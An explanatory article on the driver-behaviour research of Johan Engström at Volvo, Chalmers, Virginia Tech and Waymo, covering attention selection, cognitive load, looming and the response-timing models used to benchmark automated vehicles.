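# Johan Engström: driver behaviour research at Volvo, Chalmers, Virginia Tech and Waymo

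## Career at Volvo, Virginia Tech and Waymo

Johan Engström is a Swedish researcher in human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they use machines, and of how to design machines accordingly. His subject is drivers: what they look at and think about on the road, and how they respond when a collision threatens. He worked for the truck maker Volvo from 2000, led a research group at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in Blacksburg, Virginia, and then joined Waymo, the American company that runs cars without a human at the wheel. There he helps to build behaviour reference models. A behaviour reference model is a simulated human driver that engineers place in the same traffic conflict as an automated vehicle, to compare how the two cope. (A traffic conflict is a situation in which road users will collide unless at least one of them changes course or speed.)

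Waymo (2022) remarked that the industry is often asked, "How safe is safe enough?" Crash statistics answer part of that question, but they are little help in judging whether a competent human would have avoided a particular crash. A simulated driver can serve as a benchmark for that if its reactions are realistic. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models of human behaviour in traffic, points out that the timing of the benchmark's response determines how quickly people expect the automated system to respond. If the simulated driver reacts slowly, the automated system can easily outperform it. Waymo's earlier reference model, NIEON, takes its response times from a 2022 paper that Engström led, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). He also co-wrote the research behind ReD, the newer model that Waymo (2026) uses to assess its automated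 driving system, the Waymo Driver.

Research on drivers relies heavily on two kinds of evidence. One is the driving simulator study, in which volunteers sit at the controls of a mock-up vehicle and drive along a road on a screen. The experimenter scripts the traffic, so every participant can meet the same braking car at the same distance, half of them while holding a phone conversation. Nobody gets hurt, and the experimenter can attribute a difference between the groups to the conversation. However, the situation is artificial, because volunteers know that they are in an experiment and tend to expect another emergency after the first.

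Naturalistic driving data are video and sensor recordings of people driving their own or their employer's vehicles in ordinary traffic, including real crashes and near-crashes. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute considers itself the pioneer of the method, which it began using more than two decades ago with recorders that ran on tape. The recordings show the seconds before a crash, which police who arrive afterwards can only guess at. But researchers don't control the conditions, and drivers who chat on the phone may differ in many other ways from those who don't.

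Experiments and naturalistic studies can give opposite results. Engström's doctoral thesis, *Understanding attention selection in driving* (2011), gives the example of phone calls. Many experiments had found that phone conversation impairs driving, while two naturalistic studies of commercial vehicles had found that drivers on hands-free calls ran a lower risk of crashing. Analysts in the 100-car study, a naturalistic project from 2006, judged inattention a contributing factor in 78% of crashes and 65% of near-crashes, but researchers lacked an account of which forms of inattention lead to crashes, and how.

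### Volvo and the doctorate

Engström took an MSc in Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems at the University of Sussex in 2000, according to *ENGSTROM Johan*, a biography on the International Telecommunication Union's website. The field studies how animals and artificial agents fit their behaviour to their surroundings, and some of its vocabulary appears in the subtitle of his thesis a decade later, *From limited capacity to adaptive behaviour*. Also in 2000, he joined the Volvo Group, which makes trucks and is a separate company from Volvo Cars. During his doctoral studies he worked at its research company, Volvo Technology. He was later Senior Technical Specialist for Safety Analysis Driver Behaviour at Volvo Group Truck Technologies.

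Some of his early research there was part of HASTE, an EU project that sought ways to measure how in-vehicle systems, such as navigation displays, affect road safety. The partners planned experiments on real and simulated motorways to compare tasks that make drivers look away from the road with tasks that only occupy the mind. Engström analysed the driving and eye-movement data from one stationary simulator and wrote the resulting 2005 paper with co-authors Emma Johansson and Joakim Östlund.

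AIDE (Adaptive Integrated Driver-vehicle Interface), another EU project of those years, aimed to bring the growing number of warnings and messages in vehicles into one interface that would adjust to the driver's situation, for instance by holding back an unimportant message in heavy traffic. Gustav Markkula, then an engineer at Volvo, was a researcher in AIDE in 2005 and 2006 and coordinated it in 2007 and 2008, according to the University of Leeds' *Professor Gustav Markkula*. Engström's own contribution is less clear. His thesis describes who did what for each of its five papers, but the only EU project he names there is HASTE.

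He did his doctorate at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg as a part-time industrial student while employed by Volvo. In the acknowledgements he thanks his managers for supporting him in this "sometimes difficult role". On 5 December 2008 he presented *A model of attention selection in driving*, his thesis for the licentiate, a Swedish degree between a master's and a doctorate. SAFER's *Licentiate seminar* (2008) names Gregor Schöner of the Ruhr University Bochum as discussion leader. The doctoral defence followed on 27 May 2011. SAFER's *Dissertation* (2011) lists John Lee of the University of Wisconsin as the opponent, the outside expert who questions the candidate in public. Engström argued that attention selection, the process that determines what a driver looks at and thinks about at each moment, is a form of adaptive behaviour rather than a by-product of limited mental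 capacity.

Engström's doctoral work was part of FICA II, a project on the causes of accidents. It was separate from HASTE and AIDE and had Swedish funding, for which Engström thanks Volvo Technology and the Swedish Vehicle Research Program. His fellow doctoral student in FICA II was Mikael Ljung Aust of Volvo Cars and Chalmers. The two of them designed the thesis's braking experiments with Matias Viström, and the two also worked out several of its main theoretical ideas together.

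Trent Victor of Volvo Technology was Engström's industrial supervisor, and Engström credits him with "a major part in the ideas" of the thesis. Victor later became senior technical leader at the Volvo Cars Safety Centre and an adjunct professor at Chalmers and at the University of Iowa. Like Engström, he then moved to Waymo, where he became director of safety research and best practices. According to Swiss Re's *Trent Victor*, he oversees the company's safety research and coordinates its work with outside groups that set industry standards.

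Markkula was another industrial doctoral student at Volvo. He moved to the University of Leeds in 2015 and now holds its Chair in Applied Behaviour Modelling. He specialises in mathematical models of road users, and he and Engström published work based on a technique Markkula developed for simulating when a driver brakes.

Jonas Bärgman, a traffic safety researcher at Chalmers, worked with Engström mostly on recordings of real crashes. Chalmers' list of Engström's publications, *Johan A Skifs Engström*, includes a 2013 analysis of inattention in crashes captured on video by on-board recorders, and a method from the same year for extracting optical measurements from such video. Researchers can use the method to measure looming, the growth of an object's image on the eye as it gets closer, which is a cue to the driver that a collision may be coming. They can then estimate what the driver could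 see, and when, in a real crash.

### Driver distraction and the Detection Response Task

While at Volvo, Engström also chaired the EU side of the US-EU Working Group on Driver Distraction and HMI (human-machine interaction). The group belonged to a joint task force on intelligent transport systems, which apply computing and communications to transport. Its subject was awkward for two governments to discuss because researchers did not agree on what counted as distraction. Engström's thesis opens with a truck driver who is deep in a phone conversation, checks his mirror before changing lane, and runs into a queue that has formed ahead. Engström asks whether the call or the glance in the mirror made the driver inattentive, and whether either counts as distraction. The answers affect estimates of how often distraction contributes to crashes. American officials, working largely from police reports,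 estimated that distracted driving played a part in 16% of fatal crashes in 2009, while the 100-car study had attributed 78% of crashes to the broader category of inattention.

His other committee post was at ISO, the international standards body, where he led the task force that standardised the Detection Response Task, or DRT. The DRT measures working memory load, which is the mental demand of a task that needs no looking; much of the literature uses the term "cognitive load" for the same thing. The procedure is simple:

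1. Every three to five seconds the driver receives a signal, either a small light or a vibration on the skin.
2. On noticing it, the driver presses a button attached to a finger.
3. The equipment records how long each press takes and how many signals the driver misses.
4. The experimenter collects these figures while the person only drives, and again while the person drives and does a second task, such as talking on the phone.
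5. Slower presses and more misses with the second task indicate that it puts a load on working memory.

Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses*, explain why such a simple task is so sensitive. People use cognitive control, a limited mental resource, for anything new or unpredictable. Pressing a button at a flash of light is easy, but few participants have ever practised it, so it requires cognitive control. A phone conversation uses the same resource, so participants press the button late.

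The same explanation limits what researchers can infer about safety from a DRT score. Drivers nearly always have to brake when something rushes towards them, so long practice has made braking for a car that suddenly looms ahead automatic, unlike responding to the DRT. Engström and colleagues knew of no study with realistic stimuli in which working memory load delayed braking for an unexpected looming object. They cite an experiment by Mantzke and Keinath in which load slowed responses to the DRT but did not change responses to pedestrians who appeared suddenly. Although a poor DRT score is good evidence that a task occupies the driver's mind, it is therefore weak evidence that the driver will brake late in an emergency.

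### Virginia Tech

Engström left Volvo some time after his thesis defence in May 2011 and before 20 March 2017, when he and Markkula gave a joint talk at a conference on fatigue in San Diego. The slides, *Simulating effects of arousal on lane keeping* (Markkula and Engström, 2017), give his affiliation as the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. He was Group Leader, Human Factors and Advanced Systems Testing, there. The talk was about whether drowsiness and working memory load, which have opposite effects on how well drivers keep their lane, are opposite ends of a single spectrum.

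Much of his published work from this period deals with the mismatch between phone experiments and real crashes. In *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance* (2017), he, Markkula, Victor and Natasha Merat of Leeds reviewed the experimental literature and proposed the cognitive control hypothesis, which is that cognitive load impairs the parts of driving that rely on cognitive control but not the automatic parts.

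The 2018 paper describes a computer simulation, based on this idea, of a well-known type of experiment in which a lead vehicle brakes and the researcher times the response of the driver behind. In such studies, phone-like tasks had delayed responses by anywhere from 50 to 1,500 milliseconds. Engström had pooled six of them, which gave ten comparisons, and found that most of the variation came from the time headway, the gap in seconds between the two vehicles when the lead vehicle begins to brake. The average response time in milliseconds was about 445 times the headway plus 286 without load, and about 882 times the headway minus 112 with load. Load therefore adds roughly 40 milliseconds at a headway of one second and nearly half a second at two seconds.

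According to the hypothesis, a driver who isn't mentally occupied can brake when the brake light ahead comes on, especially if the experimenter has asked for a fast response. In everyday traffic a brake light often requires no braking, so this response never becomes automatic, and a driver busy with a conversation largely loses it. That driver has to wait until the vehicle ahead visibly looms, which takes longer when the gap is larger. The simulation adds up two signals over time, a strongly weighted one from looming and a weakly weighted one from the brake light, and the simulated driver brakes when the sum crosses a threshold. Cognitive control adds a boost, which the simulation switches off for a driver under load.

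If this is right, many experiments on phone use measured how quickly people obey an instruction to brake at a light, and the long delays they found should not carry over directly to real emergencies. The evidence is only suggestive, because there are just ten comparisons, several of the original papers reported speeds and distances so incompletely that Engström had to estimate the headways, and the authors describe their fit as approximate.

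He was also working on automated trucks. *Virginia Tech Transportation Institute discusses key issues*, an Automotive IQ interview with him ahead of a conference where he was to speak, is mostly about platooning, in which trucks linked by radio follow one another closely to cut air resistance. He estimated that the leading truck could save about 5% of its fuel and the one behind 10%. Because trucking companies have small margins and fuel is typically their largest operating cost, he thought platooning had a strong business case even at low levels of automation. When the trucks belong to rival firms, however, someone has to compensate the leader for its smaller savings. He considered cooperation between fleets a bigger challenge than cooperation between truck brands.

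He was definite that in a pair of trucks, the one with the stronger brakes should follow, because otherwise the follower might not be able to stop in time if the leader braked hard. When asked about software, he said he knew too little about software engineering to answer in detail.

He thought the main obstacle was testing. Developers would have to show in the real world that an automated system handles every rare case and does not unintentionally change the behaviour of its own driver or the surrounding traffic. He expected this to require extensive naturalistic data collection and computer simulation. He also thought the safety benefits of platooning were significant but harder to quantify than the fuel savings.

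### Waymo

Engström most likely moved to Waymo between 2018 and September 2022. The 2018 simulation paper still gives his Virginia Tech address, and by September 2022 Waymo was presenting his paper on response timing as part of its own safety research. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists him as corresponding author with a Waymo address. His Waymo papers don't give his job title.

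Engström's older collaborations continued after he moved to Waymo. *World Model Learning From Demonstrations With Active Inference*, by Wei, Garcia and colleagues, brings together researchers from Texas A&M University, Markkula at Leeds, and Engström with two Waymo colleagues. Active inference is a framework from neuroscience in which an agent chooses the actions it expects to bring the least surprise and to reduce its uncertainty.

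Engström has also presented the approach under his own name, with five Waymo co-authors, in an undated workshop poster titled *Active inference as a general framework for modeling human driving behavior* (Engström, O'Kelly and colleagues). The poster sets out a programme in which one kind of model would cover how drivers manage uncertainty, respond to urgent conflicts and interact socially. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) covers the part about urgent conflicts. This joint paper by Waymo and Delft University of Technology appeared in *Nature Communications*, with Engström as second author.

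## The doctoral thesis on attention in driving

In his thesis, Engström tried to resolve the conflict between experimental and naturalistic findings on phone calls while driving. David Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah had suggested, based on their experiments, that phone users might be as impaired as drunk drivers. But Engström reports that hands-free conversation had odds ratios of 0.44 and 0.65 in the two naturalistic studies of professional drivers. An odds ratio compares how common an activity is just before dangerous events with how common it is in ordinary driving, and a value below one indicates lower risk. Text messaging, which takes the eyes off the road, had odds ratios of 23 and 164 in the same studies.

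These ratios cover much more than crashes. The study behind the 0.44 figure mainly found a lower risk of close calls, since only 21 of its roughly 4,450 events were crashes and most of the others were unintended drifts out of the lane or conflicts that ended without a crash.

### Attention as a limited resource

Most applied researchers at the time thought phone calls harmed driving because the mind has a limited capacity for processing, and performance suffers when two tasks together exceed it. Resource theories treat this capacity as a supply that a person divides between tasks. Wickens's multiple resource theory, the version that dominated human factors, has separate supplies for seeing and hearing, among other things, and two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. According to bottleneck theories, the mind can choose only one response at a time, so a second task has to wait.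 Salvucci and Taatgen's bottleneck model predicts that a driver with a loaded working memory will correct the steering less often, wander more within the lane and brake later by a fixed amount.

On this view, the truck driver in Engström's example ran into the queue because his phone conversation used up capacity that he needed for the road. Engström accepted that capacity is limited, but he objected that researchers had built these theories around experiments in which people perform two tasks on command, so the theories explained little about how drivers choose where to look in ordinary traffic. He relied on work by Summala and colleagues, who filmed drivers at junctions where a two-way cycle path crossed the road. Drivers turning right seldom looked right, because the cars that threatened them came from the left, and this led to collisions with cyclists coming from the right. Overload is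 a poor explanation for these collisions, because the drivers had learned to expect danger from the left.

### Attention selection as adaptive behaviour

Engström's alternative starts from the idea that drivers want to get somewhere, and perhaps finish a conversation, without feeling at risk. He distinguishes a safety zone, whose edge is the point where a crash becomes unavoidable, from a comfort zone, within which the driver feels no discomfort. The distance between the two edges is the safety margin. Drivers normally make only the effort they need to stay comfortable, but they can make more. In an experiment by van der Hulst and colleagues, drivers with time to spare increased their margins in fog. Drivers on a tight schedule did not, but they reacted more accurately when the car ahead slowed, apparently because they were paying closer attention.

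The truck driver takes this route several times a week and has changed lanes at this spot hundreds of times without incident. Looking in the mirror there feels comfortable, but this time the queue has made it dangerous.

In his licentiate thesis, Engström (2008) based a first model on the biased competition hypothesis from neuroscience, according to which representations in the brain compete and both the senses and the person's goals tilt the competition. The core of the doctoral thesis is a later version, which Engström, Victor and Markkula (2013) published as the book chapter *Attention selection and multitasking in everyday driving*. The competitors in it are schemata, which are units of action control such as "keep in lane", "look left" or "recognise traffic light". Attention is the set of schemata active at a given moment. Applied to the truck driver, the mechanism works like this:

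1. The familiar stretch before his exit activates a schema for the whole task of leaving the road there. This takes no thought, because he has seen the scene so often.
2. That schema activates the smaller ones that usually go with it, such as checking the mirror and steering right. Engström defines expectancy as this activation in advance.
3. Active schemata suppress their rivals, so checking the mirror suppresses watching the road ahead.
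4. A schema that the driver has used many times in the same circumstances is strong and runs by itself. A weak one, such as watching for a queue where there has never been one, needs a boost from cognitive control, and the phone conversation needs cognitive control too.
5. Value also tilts the competition. If the conversation matters to him, the schemata for talking have an advantage over others.
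6. The queue forms. A truck or car growing rapidly in his view would activate braking almost at once, but he is looking at the mirror.

Psychologists had tended to assume that attention takes effort when goals direct it and is automatic when something in view captures it. Following a framework by Trick and Enns, Engström treated effort and direction as separate matters, which gives four modes of selection:

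| | Something in view captures attention | Goals and expectations direct attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic** | Reflex: braking for a vehicle that suddenly looms | Habit: checking the mirror before a routine lane change |
| **Controlled** | Exploration: looking at billboards on an empty road | Deliberation: working out an unfamiliar junction |

Habit matters most for everyday driving. The truck driver checks his mirrors for a purpose but without effort, a combination that the usual division of attention left out.

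Engström adopted Regan and colleagues' definition of inattention as "insufficient, or no attention, to activities critical for safe driving". In the model, inattention occurs when schemata critical for safety are not active enough, for whatever reason. Distraction is the narrower case in which schemata that are not critical for safety compete with the critical ones and weaken them. They can do this by drawing the driver's eyes away, suppressing similar schemata or using up cognitive control.

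By these definitions, the truck driver was inattentive to the road ahead, but the mirror check does not count as distraction if checking for traffic is critical for safe driving. The call counts as distraction only if it weakened an activity that is critical for safe driving, and the crash alone does not show that it did. Engström admits that the model does not determine which activities are critical for safety. This gap matters because the same glance would have been good driving if the queue had formed a minute later.

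He also proposed that attention provides two barriers against crashes. The proactive barrier is anticipation, which keeps drivers out of critical situations, and the reactive barrier is the last-second reflex. The truck driver lost both. Engström applied the scheme to eight rear-end crashes from the 100-car study. In seven of them, the driver was looking away when the vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly, and in the eighth the driver had fallen asleep. In four of eight randomly chosen near-crashes, the driver had glanced away in the same way but looked back in time. The sample is tiny, and Engström worked from sensor data and written summaries because the videos were not public. He could rarely tell from the summaries why a driver had looked away, so the analysis supports the reactive half of the scheme much better than the proactive half.

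### The three experiments

The 2005 paper, from the HASTE project, covered 120 participants driving on motorways: 48 in a fixed simulator, 48 in a moving one and 24 in an instrumented car in real traffic. In the visual task, they searched for a target arrow among other arrows on a screen above the centre console. In the working memory task, they listened to a series of sounds and counted the target sounds. Each task had three levels of difficulty.

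With the visual task, participants slowed down in all three settings and made more steering corrections. Their position in the lane varied more in the fixed simulator, but not on the real road, where they also kept their glances at the screen shorter. With the working memory task, they did not slow down, their gaze concentrated on the centre of the road, and in both simulators they kept their lane more steadily than when they were only driving. Lane keeping was also steadier on the real road, but the difference was not statistically significant. Steadier lane keeping is the opposite of what the bottleneck model predicts, and a single scale of "workload" cannot describe the effects of both tasks.

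For the 2010 paper, 40 participants in a simulator followed a vehicle that braked hard six times. The researchers took care to make the first time a surprise. Half of the participants counted backwards in sevens from a three-digit number, which loaded their working memory. Engström expected this load to have little effect the first time, when the response should be a reflex, and to slow responses more later, when participants could use their expectations. Contrary to this prediction, load delayed the release of the accelerator by 178 milliseconds on average, and the delay did not grow with repetition. Both groups also learned equally well from experience, with responses 374 milliseconds faster the second time than the first.

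Engström revised his hypothesis. He proposed that participants had responded to the brake lights, which takes cognitive control, and that people can learn to expect an event without cognitive control. The third experiment tested these ideas on 48 participants, who drove a simulated route twelve times. On six of the laps, an oncoming car suddenly turned across their path at a junction, with no brake lights to warn them. Half of the participants counted backwards in sevens. The researchers also told half of them to stay as close to the centre of the lane as they could.

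This time, load did not delay braking. On the first occasion, when the turn was unexpected, the loaded participants were if anything slightly quicker to look at the turning car. With repetition, both groups braked sooner and glanced at the oncoming car more often. But only the participants without a counting task commonly changed their strategy, by braking before the car had begun to turn or by staring at it for a long time. Loaded participants also looked at fewer roadside billboards and remembered less of what was on them.

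The main finding of the thesis is that working memory load impairs controlled actions and largely spares automatic ones. The thesis also suggests why load improves lane keeping. On an easy road, drivers let the vehicle wander a little and use their spare cognitive control to look around. A demanding conversation stops them looking around, so their gaze returns to the road and their automatic steering gets better visual information. Consistent with this, load did not improve lane keeping in participants who were already trying to stay in the centre.

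The support is incomplete, though. Engström had predicted that load would make those participants *worse* at lane keeping, as Salvucci and Beltowska had found in 2008, but it did not. He suggested that differences in road curvature and driving experience might explain this. The braking results also come from two experiments that differed in the danger drivers faced as well as in the brake lights. Engström proposed running the same surprise braking event with and without brake lights, but the thesis does not include that experiment.

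If the finding is right, the conversation may have done harm before the truck driver saw the queue, by making him less likely to interpret signs of trouble further ahead and postpone his usual mirror check in response. It probably did not delay his braking once he saw the queue.

### The cognitive control hypothesis and later tests

Six years after the thesis, Engström and colleagues developed this finding into the cognitive control hypothesis. In the experiments they reviewed, cognitive load consistently impaired tasks that were unpractised or inherently variable, but sometimes improved well-practised, consistent ones.

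The hypothesis would be circular if "automatic" just meant "unaffected by load", because no experiment could then refute it. Engström and colleagues reply that automaticity comes from repeated practice in which the same signal always calls for the same response. Researchers can therefore, in principle, predict from a driver's experience which actions load will impair. This is difficult to do because, as Nilsson (2018) points out in *Mind off driving*, a licentiate thesis at Chalmers, no validated method exists for determining how much cognitive control a driving task requires.

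Several results that fit the hypothesis predate it, so they are among the findings it had to explain. In a 2007 simulator study, Muttart and colleagues switched off the lead vehicle's brake lights and found that load delayed responses only when traffic further ahead gave advance warning of the braking. In a 2003 test-track study by Cooper and colleagues, drivers turned left through gaps in traffic. Load did not affect the gaps they accepted on a dry road. On a wet road, drivers without a second task waited for longer gaps, but drivers under load did not.

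Nilsson, Ljung Aust, Engström and colleagues reported a newer test in *Effects of cognitive load on response time* (2018). They used the n-back task, in which people compare each item they hear with one that came one or two items earlier. In a simulator, the n-back task slowed 16 participants' button presses in the Detection Response Task. Another 24 drove on a simulated rural road for about 40 minutes before a car overtook them and suddenly braked. The car loomed as soon as it started to brake, and the n-back task did not affect how quickly they released the accelerator or braked.

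This is what the hypothesis predicts, and the surprise was more realistic than in most earlier studies. However, the study found no effect among 24 people in three conditions, and a sample that small could have missed a modest delay. Engström and Ljung Aust, his collaborator on the thesis experiments, also co-wrote the study.

Nilsson also recorded where 36 drivers looked as they passed simulated junctions and hidden exits. During the n-back task, they spent more of the time looking straight ahead. They still made some sideways glances at the normal moments, but they missed others and did not make up for them later. When the task became harder while drivers were looking ahead, they took longer to look away, but when it became harder during a sideways glance, they were no slower to look back at the road. Nilsson suggests that looking ahead is the automatic default and that looking away requires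 cognitive control, although drivers may also simply have waited until their eyes were on the road before concentrating on the task. Her doctoral thesis, *Effects of cognitive tasks on car drivers' behaviors and physiological responses* (2022), concludes that cognitive load impairs behaviour that requires cognitive control, for example at junctions, but does not impair braking triggered by looming.

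The hypothesis explains why phone calls might do no harm on a routine drive, but it does not by itself explain why they would lower the risk. Engström suggested that conversation may keep professional drivers alert on long, monotonous routes and may keep their eyes on the road ahead. The 100-car study found no protective effect among private motorists, which fits the idea about alertness. Nilsson mentions another possibility, that drivers who are talking are not texting. Engström also warned that naturalistic analyses typically covered only about five seconds before an event, so they could miss a call that had led the driver to misread the situation earlier.

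### Replies from defenders of limited capacity

Resource theorists can accept Engström's results and keep their theory by saying that an automatic task demands no resources. Engström granted this, but objected that resource theories do not specify in advance which tasks are automatic. His own theory does so in principle, based on how consistent the practice has been, but this advantage is smaller than it looks without a way to measure the demand for cognitive control.

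Salvucci and Beltowska's experiment supports bottleneck theories, because silently rehearsing a list of digits both delayed braking and worsened lane keeping. Engström attributed the worse lane keeping to the instruction to stay in the centre of the lane. But he gave a similar instruction and could not reproduce the effect, so their result still counts against his account.

Researchers who consider phone calls dangerous also interpret the concentrated gaze differently. Strayer and colleagues take it as a sign that drivers have stopped scanning for hazards, and Nilsson's finding that drivers missed glances at junctions supports this interpretation. Strayer and Fisher went further in 2016, writing that cognitively distracted drivers are slower to take evasive action when they need to. Nilsson considers that claim unwarranted for dangers that loom, but she expects delays in complex junctions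 where drivers must negotiate with several other road users.

The two sides are closer than this dispute suggests. In *Hierarchical Control and Driving* (2013), Medeiros-Ward, Cooper and Strayer describe a simulated drive in which gusts of wind made the steering less predictable, so drivers needed more attention to hold their lane. A second mental task in the wind made them worse at it. The researchers explain this by combining limited-capacity attention with automatic routines, much as Engström's model combines strong habits with a limited supply of cognitive control. The two sides still disagree about how much of real driving is routine. Naturalistic recordings are of limited help with that, because a camera can show that a driver is talking but not how hard he is thinking.

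## How quickly drivers respond to danger, and Waymo's NIEON model

Road designers, crash investigators and engineers of warning systems have long relied on standard figures for how quickly a driver brakes. In an influential 2000 review, Marc Green proposed 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected signal such as a brake light, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise such as something suddenly entering the road. Summala replied the same year that drivers can respond to highly unexpected events in a second or less if the situation is urgent enough.

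Engström's research supports Summala. In the braking experiments he pooled, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, mostly because the gap between the vehicles differed. If reaction time were a fixed property of the driver's brain, similar drivers would not take three times as long in one experiment as in another.

It is also unclear when to start timing a driver's response. In a laboratory, the experimenter can tell people to brake when a light comes on. On the road, a driver may watch a car approach along a side street for several seconds, expecting it to give way, before it pulls out in front of him. The car was visible the whole time, so the hazard did not appear at any single moment.

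### The mathematics of looming

Much of Engström's work on response timing relies on looming. An object of width W at distance d takes up an angle of about W/d radians in the driver's view (a radian is about 57 degrees). If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at about Wv/d² radians per second. For a car 1.8 metres wide, 30 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 10 metres per second:

- The angle is 1.8 / 30 = 0.06 radians.
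- It grows at 1.8 × 10 / 30² = 0.02 radians per second.
- The angle divided by its growth is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3 seconds, which is the time to contact.

The width cancels out in the last step and leaves d/v, so a driver could in principle judge the time to contact from the image without knowing the car's size, distance or speed. Researchers call this ratio tau. They often use its inverse, which rises as the collision approaches and is 0.33 per second here.

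Because the distance is squared, looming stays weak for most of an approach and then rises steeply. At the same closing speed, the image grows four times as fast at 15 metres as at 30 metres.

### What recordings of real crashes showed

Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. Of these, 257 came from cars in SHRP 2, an American naturalistic study with more than 3,000 drivers. The other 100 came from cars, trucks and buses in commercial fleets in the United States and Africa.

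Annotators marked when each driver was looking at the road and measured the width of the vehicle ahead in the video images. The researchers used these widths to calculate looming. To find the start of braking, they fitted each vehicle's acceleration record with a constant level, then a straight ramp as the driver pressed the pedal, then another constant level. After exclusions, they could compare braking with looming in 264 events.

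Most drivers braked soon after inverse tau reached about 0.2 per second, which corresponds to five seconds from contact at a constant closing speed. In 142 events, the driver was looking away when looming passed that level. Of these drivers, 141 braked within a second of looking back, after 0.42 seconds on average. In the other 122 events, the driver could see looming pass that level, and timing varied more. In this group, 80 drivers braked within the following second, 20 braked earlier and 22 braked later.

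Brake lights explained much less. In 59% of the events, the lights of the vehicle ahead were on throughout the period analysed, and in 7% they never came on. In the remaining 90 events, the driver could see them come on but usually braked more than a second later, and sometimes five or six seconds later. Markkula and colleagues concluded that the long reaction times in the literature mostly measure how long a situation takes to become urgent, rather than how long drivers take to respond once it is.

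The recordings are biased because they would leave out drivers who responded early enough to prevent an emergency. Markkula and colleagues give two reasons why this bias cannot be the main explanation for the response timing. It would explain the shortage of early responses, but not the cluster of responses just after the 0.2 level. Their timing model also explained 73% of the variation in average response times across four simulator studies, which included every participant. The second argument is stronger, although it rests on only four averages.

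The finding that drivers who looked back later, in more urgent situations, responded faster has a different limitation. A driver who looks back when inverse tau is 1 per second has about a second before impact, so a braking response that took longer than that could not appear in the data. Some of the pattern would therefore exist even if urgency had no effect on drivers.

The study also does not establish which measure of looming matters to drivers. Markkula and colleagues treat 0.2 per second as roughly equivalent to an image growth of 0.02 radians per second, and both describe their recordings about equally well. In the example above, however, the approaching driver reaches the first level at 50 metres and the second two seconds later, at 30 metres.

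### Evidence accumulation

A threshold describes when drivers brake on average, but not why they brake at that level or why they differ so much. People in controlled tests who expect looming can detect it at about 0.003 radians per second. In the example, they would detect it at about 77 metres, nearly five seconds before it reaches 0.02 radians per second.

The researchers' preferred explanation is evidence accumulation, the mechanism that Engström's 2018 simulation also used: looming and brake lights add up as evidence for braking until the total reaches a threshold. An indicator that suggests the vehicle ahead is about to leave the lane counts against braking. Random fluctuations in the brain add noise. An approach then has three stages:

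1. Looming is too weak to add anything, so the driver does not respond to it.
2. Looming adds up slowly. Noise has a large influence, so some drivers brake much earlier than others.
3. Looming is strong and adds up quickly, so nearly everyone brakes after a short delay.

This would explain why drivers who looked back late responded quickly and consistently, while those who watched the danger develop varied more in how quickly they responded. It also fits some of the latest responses in the recordings, such as one to a vehicle that signalled it was leaving the motorway and then stopped in its lane. The authors call that observation anecdotal, and they did not fit an accumulation model to the recordings.

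### Expected and unexpected looming

When the vehicle ahead signals and then stops, the driver behind often doesn't brake right away as it looms, because they expect it to turn off in a moment. This is a problem for any theory in which looming itself triggers braking. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) explained the behaviour with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to keep its prediction errors small.

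The brain can reduce an error by changing the prediction or by changing what it senses. A driver following a car along an otherwise empty motorway predicts no looming. If the car ahead slows, its image grows, and the driver can accept that the gap is closing, brake until the growth stops, or do both. The brain also gives more weight to errors in signals it treats as reliable. In fog, for instance, it makes sense to steer by nearby lane markings rather than the faint curve of the road ahead.

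According to this account, drivers respond to the mismatch between expected and actual looming. In the thesis, expectancy meant that a habit was already active, but here it means what the driver expects to see. When the driver expects no looming, the mismatch equals the looming, so the new theory and the old one predict the same response. Their predictions differ when the driver expects the gap to close, as behind a car that is turning off.

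*Great expectations* is a theoretical paper, and its explanation has a weakness. Researchers can't observe what a driver expected, so they could explain almost any response time afterwards by assuming a suitable expectation. Testing the theory requires a rule for determining what the driver expected.

### From surprise to a response time

At Waymo, Engström and three colleagues wrote such rules. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, start the clock at the first evidence that contradicts what a driver would normally expect. They call this evidence surprising. An annotator applies the method to a recording in four steps:

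1. State what the driver expects, such as "the vehicle ahead will continue", and what happens instead, such as "it brakes".
2. Mark the first surprising evidence the driver could see. A brake light counts on an open motorway but not on the approach to a red light, where everyone expects it. Braking harder than 3 metres per second squared is surprising anywhere.
3. Mark the point at which the driver could no longer doubt what was happening. For a braking vehicle, this is when its image grows at 0.05 radians per second.
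4. Take the time between the two marks, called the ramp-up time, as a measure of how quickly the evidence arrived.

Other types of conflict have different timing rules. If a car cuts in from the next lane, response time is measured from when it begins to move sideways, and the ramp-up ends when it crosses the lane boundary. Engström and colleagues estimate that about thirty such scenarios cover most real events, but in this paper they tested the method only on rear-end conflicts.

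The data again came from SHRP 2. Annotators examined 60 randomly selected events and excluded those in which the driver looked away, was drowsy or did not respond, along with a few that had technical problems. That left 36. A straight line fitted to them gave:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds)

The predicted response time is 0.63 seconds if the evidence arrives all at once and 1.57 seconds if it builds up over two seconds. Green's 1.25 seconds for a brake light is therefore about twice the prediction for the most abrupt events and too short for gradual ones.

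The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so the line explains only about 30% of the variation between individual events. It did better with averages from four simulator studies, of which Engström had co-written three:

| Gap when the vehicle ahead braked | Ramp-up time | Observed average response | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 1.5 s | 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
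| 1.5 s | 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 2.5 s | 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

Engström and colleagues calculate that the model explains 62% of the variation between these averages. Its largest error, 0.8 seconds, is for the most gradual event. But the longest ramp-up in the data they fitted was only 2.2 seconds, so they had to extrapolate for three of the four studies.

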